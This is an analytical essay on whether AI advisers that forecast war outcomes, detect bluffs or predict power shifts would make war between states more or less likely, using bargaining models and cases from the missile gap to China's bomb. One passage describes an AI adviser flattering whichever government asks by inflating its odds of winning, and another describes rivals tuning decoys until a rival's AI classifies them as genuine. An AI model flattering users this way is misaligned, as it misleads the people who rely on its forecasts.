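The remaining assumption, common priors, matters even if rivals share all their data. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped it in a 2004 model of bargaining between two nations. *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam, 2006) explains that the two nations in the model begin with different beliefs about which of them would win if they fought to a decisive end, so they may disagree even if neither has a secret.

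Suppose A thinks it has a 75% chance of winning a war, while B thinks A's chance is only 25%. Both then study the same evidence, which is nine times as likely to appear if A would win as if B would. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate of its chance rises to 96% and B's estimate of A's chance rises to 75%. The gap falls from 50 percentage points to 21, which is still slightly too large for a deal if combined war costs are 0.2. Most peacetime evidence about a future war is weaker than this, and much of the strongest evidence comes from fighting itself.

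Fey and Ramsay prove that different priors are strategically equivalent to certain mistakes in processing information, and they object that assuming different priors doesn't explain where the different beliefs come from. Two AI advisers could form different beliefs because they learned from different military histories, use different assumptions about morale or supply, or weigh the same past wars differently. So even if both governments had capable advisers and access to the same data, the advisers could still disagree about who would win.

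One remedy is for both sides to use the same or similar models. Kreps thinks the uniformity that critics dislike in AI writing and art would be an advantage in a military crisis, because even partial agreement about what a manoeuvre would lead to could give diplomats a common starting point. She considers a single system run by the United Nations unrealistic. Instead, governments and companies would build their own simulations but use common testing procedures, input assumptions and formats for the results.

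The same model will produce different forecasts if the two sides give it different secret information. If A and B each entered the condition of its own army, the model would return the conflicting estimates of 0.65 and 0.35 in the table. Using the same model therefore reduces disagreement only to the extent that the rivals also share the information they enter.

Similar models may also make the same mistake, and the effect depends on what the mistake is about. Suppose the true odds are even, but the model both sides use overrates A's weapons and gives A a 70% chance of winning. Both sides would then prefer peace to war under any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. They would avoid war, but B would probably concede more than it would have lost on average by fighting. If B later found the error and A did not believe B, the only division both would still accept is 0.6 for A.

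A shared tendency to flatter users would be worse. Brundage notes in the same collection as Kreps that AI systems readily pander to human biases. Suppose two evenly matched sides used the same model, and it added 15 percentage points to the chances of whichever side was asking. Each would hear that it had a 65% chance of winning, and the bargaining range would disappear even though neither side had secrets. A government could test for this by asking the question from its rival's point of view and comparing the answers.

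Rivals could also agree on a mistake that frightens both of them, for example by overrating the advantage of striking first. Comparing their forecasts would then reveal no disagreement about the odds and would only make them more confident. Kreps acknowledges that even shared AI systems could reinforce false assumptions if governments relied on them too heavily or treated their results as neutral truth. She proposes testing the systems early and agreeing on how to respond to known failures. This would help with failures that testers can find, but they can't check a forecast of who would win a war, because that would require running many real wars.

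### Satellites and secret alliances

Researchers can't yet compare crises with and without AI advisers, but reconnaissance satellites offer a partial parallel. They gave some governments a much better view of their rivals, and those rivals knew it. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined which pairs of states had disputes with high casualties between 1950 and 2010. States with reconnaissance satellites were less likely to be the target of a serious attack, and the effect was strongest when both states in a pair had them. The result held after the researchers adjusted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

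In an essay for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke attribute the effect to the openness of satellite spying. Most spying works only if the target doesn't know about it. A country that secretly finds a gap in a rival's defences can't mention it in negotiations, because the rival would close it, so the country is tempted to use the knowledge in an attack. Everyone knows that satellites are there, and a country can't easily hide from them or destroy them without risking war. An attacker therefore expects the defender to see its forces gathering. Military advantages that both sides can see, and that neither can quickly undo, usually lead to concessions rather than war.

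AI forecasts could fall on either side of this distinction. A forecast based on satellite images that both governments have would be much like the satellites. A government that based its forecast on data stolen from a rival's computers would be in the spy's position, because it couldn't explain its confidence without losing its source. The forecast from stolen data might well be more accurate, but it would be less useful for reaching a settlement.

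The study can't show that satellites caused all of the difference. Countries that operate them tend to be rich and powerful, and several have nuclear weapons, so they may differ from other countries in ways the adjustments missed. Much of the effect may also come from satellites making surprise attacks harder, which would reduce war even if the two sides disagreed about who would win a long war.

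In Ukraine, better information about the number and position of troops did not produce an accurate shared forecast of how they would fight. Early and Gartzke noted in Good Authority, a political science site, that Russia had relied on disguised troops and surprise in 2014, but could not covertly seize a much larger part of the country. Russia invaded openly in February 2022, after satellite images had shown its forces gathering near the border for months. Ukraine and its supporters could see where many of the Russian units were. Russia still appears to have expected a quick victory that its army could not deliver.

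Secret alliances have historically given governments important knowledge about their own strength that their rivals lacked. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied these alliances in a 2016 article on mutual optimism. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they concluded that bargaining breaks down when a state's hidden capabilities are greater than its opponent expects, and that mutual optimism is a significant cause of conflict. A government that gave its AI adviser the text of a secret treaty would get a better forecast of its own chances. But unless its rival also knew of the treaty, the two sides would then disagree more about who would win.

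### AI makes strength harder to measure

AI may also change the balance of power that governments are trying to forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that it is much easier to count planes or missiles than to measure AI, and that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks. Both sides could then go to war believing they had good reason to expect victory.

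Even small differences of opinion about AI could eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A and B have evenly matched conventional forces. A thinks that its own AI raises its chance of winning by 0.15 and that B's AI makes no difference, while B believes the reverse. A then puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.35, so there is again no bargaining range. Both beliefs could be reasonable, because each side has seen its own system work in exercises and knows its rival's mainly from public tests, rumours and intelligence reports.

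Kreps recognises this difficulty, noting that developers can keep most of their progress inside code, data and private computing centres, where outsiders can't assess it. She assumes moderate openness, in which governments and rival companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. She also concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China, for example, might decide that secrecy gives it an edge in a crisis. AI can therefore bring the rivals' forecasts together as she hopes only if they first reveal a good deal to each other.

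Those signs would also have to be relevant to fighting. A high score on a public test shows that a system can solve the test's problems, but not how well an army has connected the system to its weapons, whether officers trust it, or whether it would keep working under attack. Governments would need shared evidence on those points to agree on the odds, and much of it would also show an enemy where to strike.

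## Can AI that sees through bluffs end bluffing?

If a rival won't reveal its strength or resolve, an AI adviser might work them out from satellite images, shipping records and leaders' speeches. If the adviser could tell a sincere threat from a bluff, the rival might no longer have an incentive to mislead, though this depends partly on what it is bluffing about.

Military strength leaves physical traces, because missiles need factories, test ranges and launch sites, but resolve is in a leader's mind, and the leader may not have decided anything yet. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados uses Boston's subway to explain the difference. Anyone can count the cars running today, but nobody can know yet how officials will decide to replace them in ten years.

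A government can know a lot about a rival's military strength but little about its intentions, or the reverse. Fey and Ramsay point out that British officials in the 1930s knew a fair amount about German armaments but were very unsure of Hitler's aims. In 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

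### How accurate would the AI have to be?

In the earlier example, B's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.3, and A doesn't know which. Suppose A puts the chance of the higher cost at 30%. Demanding 0.9 of the province would give A 0.62 on average, so A instead demands 0.65, which B accepts at either cost, and there is no war. B keeps 0.35 whether it is resolute (the lower cost) or irresolute (the higher cost). If A's AI detects that B is irresolute, A demands 0.9 and B keeps only 0.1. An irresolute B would give up as much as a quarter of the province's value to defeat the AI by hiding evidence, jamming sensors or planting false data. A resolute B has little reason to help the AI, since it can expect 0.35 either way.

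The table shows what happens if the AI makes mistakes. The AI's accuracy is the chance that it classifies B correctly. This chance is the same for both kinds of B, and A knows it.

| AI's accuracy | A's demand if the AI reports a bluff | Chance of war | A's average | Irresolute B's average if it bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.65 | none | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 67% | 0.9 | 23% | 0.666 | 0.183 |
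| 90% | 0.9 | 7% | 0.707 | 0.125 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.7% | 0.723 | 0.103 |
| 100% | 0.9 | none | 0.725 | 0.100 |

At 55% accuracy, the AI is too unreliable for A to act on. Above about 58%, A does better by demanding 0.9 whenever the AI reports a bluff. If B is actually resolute, it refuses and fights. The chance of war jumps from zero to about 29% at this threshold, then falls as the AI improves further. A mediocre detector makes war more likely than having no detector, but A would still use it because it raises A's average share.

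An irresolute B gets 0.1 whether it admits its weakness or is caught bluffing, so it gains on average by bluffing if the AI's accuracy is anything below 100%. Lower accuracy is enough to deter B if bluffing requires spending or being caught carries a penalty. If B has to spend 0.01 on parades and troop movements to make the bluff convincing, the AI must catch more than 96% of bluffs to deter it. If B spends nothing on the bluff but loses another 0.05 in reputation when caught, the AI must catch more than 83%.

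B must also know how well the AI detects bluffs. If B thinks the AI catches half of all bluffs when it catches nearly all, B will keep bluffing. A could demonstrate the AI's accuracy by explaining how it caught an earlier bluff, but B would then learn what to hide next time.

Experiments on lie detection have found much lower accuracy than this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a review of many experiments, found that people distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model on true and false statements that people had written about their weekend plans. The model was right about 67% of the time. A minority of participants asked for its prediction, but those who did relied on it heavily when deciding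 whom to accuse. At about 67% accuracy, the AI in the table creates a 23% chance of war where there was none.

An AI would probably find it harder to judge a national leader. Officials draft and rehearse what leaders say in a crisis, and researchers can confidently label few past threats as sincere or as bluffs. A leader may also threaten war sincerely and then back down.

### Resolve can be undecided, and it can change

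A government may not know its own resolve. Gibilisco and colleagues note that American administrations privately tried to gauge how much war would hurt them politically at home before the Gulf War in 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A rival that read all their files before those assessments were made would not have found the answer, and would have had to forecast for itself how Americans would react.

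In their model, a war can also start because a rival doesn't know whether a state has found out its own cost of fighting. The rival may make a harsh offer because a state that has learned war would be very costly will accept it. A state that hasn't found out its cost may reject the offer and fight. This can happen when uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war.

Bluffing can also change resolve. Suppose an irresolute B publicly vows never to give up more than 0.65 of the province, so backing down would now cost its leader 0.05 in humiliation at home. A's AI correctly reports that war would cost B 0.3, and A demands 0.9. If B accepts, it keeps 0.1 of the province, but the humiliation reduces the value of that outcome to 0.05. B expects 0.1 from war, so it fights. The AI was right about the cost of war, but B's false claim of resolve became partly true when the vow made backing down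 worse for B. A would have to reduce its demand to 0.85 to avoid war.

### Why poker programs bluff

Better play has not eliminated bluffing in poker. Libratus, a program built by the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, bluffed regularly when it beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Its strategy approximates an equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

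Suppose a poker player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one and can bet 100 chips into a pot of 100. If the player never bluffs, the opponent will fold to every bet and the player will win nothing extra with good hands, but if the player always bluffs, the opponent will always call. In equilibrium, one bet in three is a bluff and the opponent calls half the time. An opponent who calls risks 100 chips to win 200 and wins one time in three, so calling and folding are equally good. A bluffer risks 100 to win 100 and succeeds half the time, so bluffing and giving up are equally good too.

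A player can know these frequencies exactly and still be unable to tell which bets are bluffs. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) presents a model of war with the same pattern. A poor country is either tough enough to attack a rich neighbour or too weak, and the neighbour can see its weapons but not whether it is tough or weak. If the neighbour thinks the country is probably weak, a tough country always arms and a weak one sometimes arms as a bluff. The neighbour sometimes refuses to pay, and war follows if the country is tough.

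An AI adviser that calculates these strategies better will therefore not stop rivals from bluffing. To do that, it would need evidence of what the other side actually has or intends, just as a poker player would need to see the opponent's cards. A government is more likely to find such evidence about missiles than about a leader's intentions.

### Could any negotiation guarantee peace?

Fey and Ramsay examine whether any form of negotiation could guarantee peace whatever each side is hiding. They use a result from economics called the revelation principle. Under this principle, any negotiation has an equivalent procedure in which both sides report their secrets to a neutral device and neither gains by lying. So if no such device could always keep the peace, no negotiation could either. They also assume that either side can reject a settlement and fight.

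If both sides know the odds and are uncertain only about each other's costs, such a procedure exists, because an arbitrator can propose the division that matches the odds. But Fey and Ramsay prove that peace is guaranteed only if a side's expected settlement doesn't depend on its resolve. If resolute states got better terms, irresolute states would pretend to be resolute, since they could do so without risking war.

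A's safe demand of 0.65 meets this condition because it gives both kinds of B the same terms. An AI that estimates B's resolve gives A a reason to offer them different terms, which the table shows is dangerous if the AI is imperfect.

Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. In the earlier example of two armies that might each be strong or weak, a side with a strong army would accept no less than 0.55. A guaranteed peace would have to give both sides that much, whether they were strong or weak, because a weak side would otherwise claim to be strong. That adds up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide, so no negotiation can guarantee peace. An outside power could make a guarantee possible by contributing the missing 0.1. Peace could also be guaranteed if fighting reduced each side's payoff by at least 0.15 instead of 0.1.

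AI could therefore do the most good by revealing strength, which is also easier to detect. If both sides had good evidence of which armies were strong, neither would have to give a weak rival the terms a strong one would demand.

States have reasons to prevent AI from seeing through their bluffs, even if they begin with no secrets. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study two states, A and B, that choose how much to arm before they bargain. They find that, in a large class of models, both states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If B were certain that A had built a large army, B would make a generous offer, and A could save money by secretly building a small one. If B were certain that the army was small, B would offer little, and A could gain by secretly building a large one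 and fighting. A therefore does best if B can't predict its choice.

States also hide their strength when they could easily prove it. During difficult negotiations in 1887, the German chancellor Bismarck proved that Germany had an ally simply by showing the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. Lindsey (2015), who gives this example in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that both strong and weak states often hide their strength anyway because secrecy helps them on the battlefield.

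### When silence gives the answer away

An AI adviser can also harm the side it advises by making that side's silence suspicious. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
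|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from doing nothing, so it makes a minor attack. The defender then gets 2, whether it is strong or weak.

Now suppose the defender has an AI that can publicly prove how strong the defender is. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof and the attacker leaves the defender alone. If the defender is weak, the AI publishes nothing. The attacker knows that the AI would have published proof of strength if there were any, so it concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack. The defender gets 3 if it is strong and −10 if it is weak, an average of −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI.

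Private advice can also hurt the side that receives it. In another of the paper's games, a defender can guess which of two equally likely facts is true, but it loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without an AI, the defender doesn't guess, and the attacker's best response leaves it with 3. If an AI privately tells the defender which fact is true, the defender always guesses correctly. But the attacker knows that the defender has this advice, so it switches to a different move, which leaves the defender with only 2.

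In both games, the defender would avoid the loss if it could commit its AI in advance to revealing nothing useful. A real government would struggle to convince a rival that it never asked its AI adviser about its own army. These games show that an informed AI can be harmful, but not how often it would be. Lindsey's argument suggests that silence may be less revealing in practice, because a rival can't conclude that a silent state is weak if strong states also keep quiet to protect their war plans.

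### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bluffed about his country's missile strength, and American satellites exposed the bluff. In August 1957 he announced that the Soviet Union had missiles that could reach any part of the globe, and the following year Moscow claimed to be mass-producing them, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The journalist Fred Kaplan told a JFK Library panel that American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have around 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961, but it had only four.

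The historian Timothy Naftali told the same panel that Khrushchev was bluffing because he was weak. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided that the Soviet Union should spend less on its military and more on consumers. He knew this would leave the country behind militarily and feared that the United States would take advantage. He also had a spy, an American army colonel named William Whalen, who could read the secret estimates that Khrushchev was trying to influence.

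The United States uncovered the bluff gradually. U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The first successful Corona satellite flew in August 1960 and reduced the uncertainty, but Day reports in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only from a satellite mission in late 1961. Until then, the unphotographed parts of Siberia could have held many missiles, and President Kennedy could not safely dismiss Soviet threats over Berlin based on even a well-founded guess. Analysts also resisted the lower numbers because they believed Moscow wanted the ability to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. A few dozen missiles could not do that, so evidence of such a small force also cast doubt on the analysts' view of Soviet intentions.

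In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the United States could retaliate with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first." American officials also showed photographs to NATO allies, expecting Soviet spies to hear about them. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, notes that the new intelligence exposed the Soviet bluff just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. The Soviet defence minister replied that the threat did not frighten his country.

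No war followed over Berlin, but Khrushchev still had too few missiles and could no longer hide the shortage. In August 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, warned that the Soviet Union knew it was behind and would probably try to correct the imbalance, according to the CIA's *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery*. By then Khrushchev, his bluff exposed, had decided to try to acquire the strength he had claimed by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities. In his memoirs, which The Cipher Brief quotes, he wrote that the missiles would have protected Cuba and equalised the "balance of power."

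Khrushchev also tried to hide the missiles he sent to Cuba. The head of his rocket forces assured him that they could pass for palm trees, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which argues that he took the risk because he thought Kennedy was weak. Satellites had shown Kennedy how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but Khrushchev still had to guess how Kennedy would respond to missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had other reasons to act, including his wish to defend an ally, so the exposed bluff alone does not explain the crisis. The crisis does show that a side may respond to exposure by trying something more dangerous.

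### Will AI help hiders or finders?

Whalen's reports let Khrushchev see how well his deception was working. A government with access to its rival's AI system, or a similar one, could test its deceptions far more quickly, changing a decoy or false document until the system classified it as genuine. The system would still score well on ordinary evidence but fail on evidence designed to fool it.

Many strategists fear that AI will find hidden missile launchers and submarines, so that one nuclear power could hope to disarm another with a first strike. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI can also help the hiding side confuse its rival's sensors and analysts. A state would then be unwise to stake its survival on having found every weapon.

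Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a similar contest over secret nuclear weapons programmes. In their model, the technology for hiding a programme starts with a score of 20 and the technology for detecting one starts with 50. Hiding technology improves steadily with commercial AI, up to a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have mostly upgraded it after crises. A programme is more likely to escape notice the further hiding technology is ahead of detection, and more states attempt one when that lead is very large.

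The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, under ordinary detection upgrades and under three larger upgrades that begin in the first year.

| Hiding technology initially doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Larger, earlier upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk if concealment technology improves slowly, but helps much less if it improves very quickly. In that case, Allison and Herzog expect more benefit from controlling the technology itself or reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons.

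Allison and Herzog present their model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, and much of its result follows from the assumption that only hiders benefit steadily from commercial AI. Inspectors can use the same AI systems to study satellite images and trade records. If inspectors adopted these systems as quickly as hiders did, the model would be much more favourable to detection. Allison and Herzog doubt that inspectors will, because their agencies are often slow to approve new tools.

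AI programmes may be harder to find than nuclear ones. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that outsiders can estimate the capacity of a data centre from satellite images, but can't easily tell which algorithms it is running or what the resulting AI can do. Judging a rival's AI will become harder if companies keep their best models for internal use. A government might need spies inside a rival's leading project to know its real strength.

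Suspicion of a hidden weapons programme can lead to war even if the programme doesn't exist. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) find that states stay at peace when they can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of a preventive attack deters any large and rapid build-up. If a state might be arming in secret, its rival may attack without conclusive proof.

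## Does an accurate forecast of a power shift make attack more likely?

Good evidence can prevent a war over a suspected weapons programme if it shows that the programme doesn't exist. It is less likely to reassure a state that knows its rival is growing stronger and expects the rival to demand more later. Whether that state attacks depends on how far its power will fall, how quickly, and how sure it is that this will happen.

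### When a declining state attacks

Suppose a declining state and a rising rival divide a good worth 1 every year. The declining state's chance of winning a war is p this year and p′ from next year on. The winner gets the whole good every year from then on, and war costs the declining state c_D and the rival c_R. Both sides value next year's good at δ times this year's, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1. The payoffs below are weighted averages over all years, with a weight of 1 − δ on this year and δ on all later years combined.

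If the declining state attacks now, it gets p − c_D on average. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole good, which adds 1 − δ to its average. From next year, the rival can get 1 − p′ − c_R by fighting and won't settle for less, so the declining state can keep at most p′ + c_R. It therefore attacks when

p − c_D > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c_R).

If δ is 0.9, p is 0.7, p′ is 0.3 and war costs each side 0.1, attacking is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the declining state attacks.

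War would leave the rival with only 0.2, so it would gladly give up part of the good for peace, but it can't give up enough. If one year's good is worth 1, all the years together are worth 10 today, and war is worth 6 to the declining state. The 0.4 a year that the declining state could still hold after its fall is worth 3.6 today. To make peace worth as much as war, the rival would have to add 2.4 this year, but the whole year's good is only 1. The rival could promise the other 1.4 from later years, but Powell shows that such a promise isn't credible if keeping it would leave the rival with less than it could get by fighting.

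The rival might borrow the missing 1.4. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang find in *War with Sovereign Debt* that such borrowing averts some preventive wars but not all. Lenders charge interest, and they may refuse to lend if the rival's rise is uncertain, because a rival that fails to rise may be unable to repay. An unlikely but extreme shift is therefore more dangerous than a likely but moderate one of the same average size. Their example is a nuclear weapons programme, which has a low chance of success in any one year but a very large effect if it succeeds. A forecast that convinced lenders the rise was coming could make it easier for the rival to borrow the payment and avoid war.

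When both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, the condition simplifies, and the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined costs of war. In the example, the fall of 0.4 exceeds the costs of 0.2, so it attacks. But if the same fall came in four yearly steps of 0.1, the rival could give up the whole good in each of the first four years. The declining state would then get about 0.61 on average, just enough to keep the peace. A forecast that gets the size of the fall right but its speed wrong could therefore lead a state into an unnecessary war.

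None of this requires either side to have private information, which is consistent with the laboratory results on shifting power in *Rationalist Experiments on War*.

### How a better forecast changes the risk

Now suppose the declining state isn't sure that its power will fall. Waiting is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 if the balance holds, compared with 0.46 if its power falls. The state therefore attacks only if it puts the chance of a fall above about 61%.

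If the state estimates a 30% chance that its relative power will fall, it waits and there is no war. With a perfect AI forecast, it would attack in the 30% of cases in which the fall was coming, so the chance of war would rise from zero to 30%. If the state estimates an 80% chance, it attacks at once. A perfect forecast would then lower the chance of war from 100% to 80%, because the state would not attack in the 20% of cases in which the balance of power was going to last.

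An imperfect forecast has different effects. The middle column of results shows them when both sides know the adviser is right 80% of the time, whether or not the fall is coming.

| Chance of a fall before any forecast | War without a forecast | War with a forecast that is 80% accurate | War with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 38% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 68% | 80% |

In the first row, a warning raises the state's estimate from 30% to 63%, which is just enough to make it attack. Out of 100 such states, 24 would attack because of a correct warning and 14 because of a false alarm. A perfect forecast would prevent the 14 attacks caused by false alarms but add 6 in cases where the weaker forecast missed a real power shift.

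In the second row, if the adviser gives no warning, the state's estimate drops to 50% and it waits. The imperfect adviser misses 16 real falls in 100 cases, and the state does not attack in those cases. Improving the adviser's accuracy to 100% would therefore raise the chance of war from 68% to 80%. In all four cases, the declining state does better on average with the forecast than without it, so it would want the forecast even when it made war more likely.

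These numbers apply only if the state must attack now or never. A state that could wait a year for clearer evidence might wait even at an estimate of 80%. The numbers also depend on the new balance lasting. A temporary fall would harm the declining state less, but it would also give the rival a reason to attack before its advantage passed.

Governments have usually had to guess at coming power shifts from past and present military strength. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub include this uncertainty in a model of war and find that it makes war less likely. Commitment problems still cause wars, but models in which states know the coming shift predict too many wars. They also find support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states. If they are right, past governments often resembled the state in the first row of the table, and a much better forecast could remove a kind of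 uncertainty that has been preventing wars.

A forecast of power also leaves out what the rival will want. By 1900 British leaders could see that the United States was overtaking their country, but they made concessions in the Americas instead of attacking. *Hedging for Better Bets* models states that are unsure whether their interests conflict. A declining state can respond with limited containment, which gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so real cooperation is easier to trust. In this model, a preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

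### Waiting until the last moment

A state that knows its rival is five years from a decisive weapon can usually enjoy five more years of peace and still attack in time. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this timing. In the model, one state runs a two-stage nuclear programme, and an observer only sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached. If attack is ever worthwhile, the observer tolerates the first stage and attacks once it finds that the programme has reached the second.

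If no news comes, the observer grows more suspicious. Suppose each stage has a 20% chance of being finished in any year, and the observer can be sure only that the other state has no bomb yet. Bas and Coe's formula then gives a 17% chance that the programme has reached the second stage after one year without news, and a 50% chance after five years. The observer may eventually attack on suspicion alone and discover that the programme was still in its first stage, which Bas and Coe call a mistaken war.

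Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars, but it generally makes war more likely overall. Suppose the observer attacks only when it has proof that the programme has reached the second stage, and that this stage has a 20% chance of success each year. If the observer has a 20% chance each year of learning the programme's stage, the contest ends in war 44% of the time and in a nuclear-armed rival the rest of the time. Raising the yearly chance of learning to 80% raises the chance of war to 76%. None of these wars is mistaken, since they all stop programmes that had reached the second stage.

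Bas and Coe find an exception when monitoring is poor and the observer is impatient. Better monitoring may then mostly reassure the observer that a programme is still at an early stage, so the observer waits longer. This lowers the risk of war but gives the programme more time to succeed.

The historical data agree with the theory. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe found that the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6% when intelligence estimates put a nuclear program less than four years from success, and 1.9% when success was further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success seemed near, though even then they usually did not attack. The evidence is limited because there were few attacks, and Bas and Coe mostly had to use American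 estimates, even when another country was the likely attacker.

### Shifts that a rival chooses

A rising state can't easily stop its population or economy from growing, but it can decide not to build a weapon. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments of this kind, which an enemy can deter if it can see them. In the worked example, a rising state that armed openly would get 0.2 from the war, minus what it had spent on weapons. It could get at least 0.2 by not arming. An accurate forecast then prevents war because the rising state knows that its enemy would see the build-up in time, so it doesn't arm.

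In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, the rival always invests when it gets the chance, because the observer doesn't punish early work and the programme always has some chance of succeeding before the observer reacts. The two models therefore differ on the effect of better warning partly because they differ on when the observer will act. A government that is confident its AI adviser can identify the last safe moment to act may let a rival begin a programme it would otherwise have deterred.

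The two sides could also agree to end the programme. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that such deals are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat of immediate conflict makes it easier to enforce. If the state building the weapon expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one. A forecast that success is near can therefore increase both the concessions needed for a deal and the risk of attack.

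### Germany in 1914

German leaders before the First World War expected Russia to be stronger by 1917. An army programme due for completion that year would add nearly half a million men to Russia's peacetime forces, and new railways, built with French loans, would bring its troops to the German border faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan. Jagow, the foreign secretary, later said that Moltke had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning.

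The forecast of Russian growth was a reasonable description of Russia's plans. But when war came, the Russians invaded East Prussia sooner than German planners had expected. They then lost badly at Tannenberg, and Russia's numbers proved a poor guide to how well its armies would fight. The Russian monarchy collapsed in 1917, the year the programme was due to finish. The war did much to cause that collapse, so we can't infer from it how powerful Russia would have been after three more years of peace.

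Germany's more serious error was overestimating its chances in 1914. Its plan to defeat France in about six weeks failed, and it fought on two fronts for years. In the worked example, a state certain that its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 attacks if its present chance is 0.7. If its present chance is only 0.5, it waits, because waiting is worth 0.46 and attacking 0.4. A better forecast of the war might therefore have kept Germany from attacking, even if Germany had been entirely right about Russia's rise.

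Historians disagree about how much this fear drove German decisions in July 1914. Some German leaders hoped that Russia would back down and leave Austria free to crush Serbia. An officer who already wants war can also use a forecast of decline to persuade others. German leaders did argue for fighting before Russia grew stronger, but that argument may not have caused the war on its own.

### China's bomb

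Early American forecasts of nuclear programmes were inaccurate. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies at the end of the Second World War thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, while Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that it would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. If American leaders had expected it that soon, those who favoured attacking first would have had a stronger argument.

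*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) draws on close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, and finds that nearly 80% of those it could test were correct. The assessments improved from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s.

*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) recounts that American intelligence expected China's first nuclear test in 1963 or 1964. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), report that the Kennedy administration began a huge intelligence effort to follow the programme. In July 1963, after studying new photographs, analysts concluded that China's programme was more ambitious than they had thought likely, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24*.

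American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a June 1963 diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that mentions an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that President Johnson's aides debated bombing the facilities in early 1964. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a possible strike. The military studied options that included nuclear weapons, and the CIA planned covert action against the test site. American officials also asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but the Soviet government wasn't interested.

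Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Analysts' forecast had been broadly right for years, but their late estimate of the test date was off by months. In August they thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because they expected China to use plutonium and believed it did not yet have enough, but the bomb used enriched uranium.

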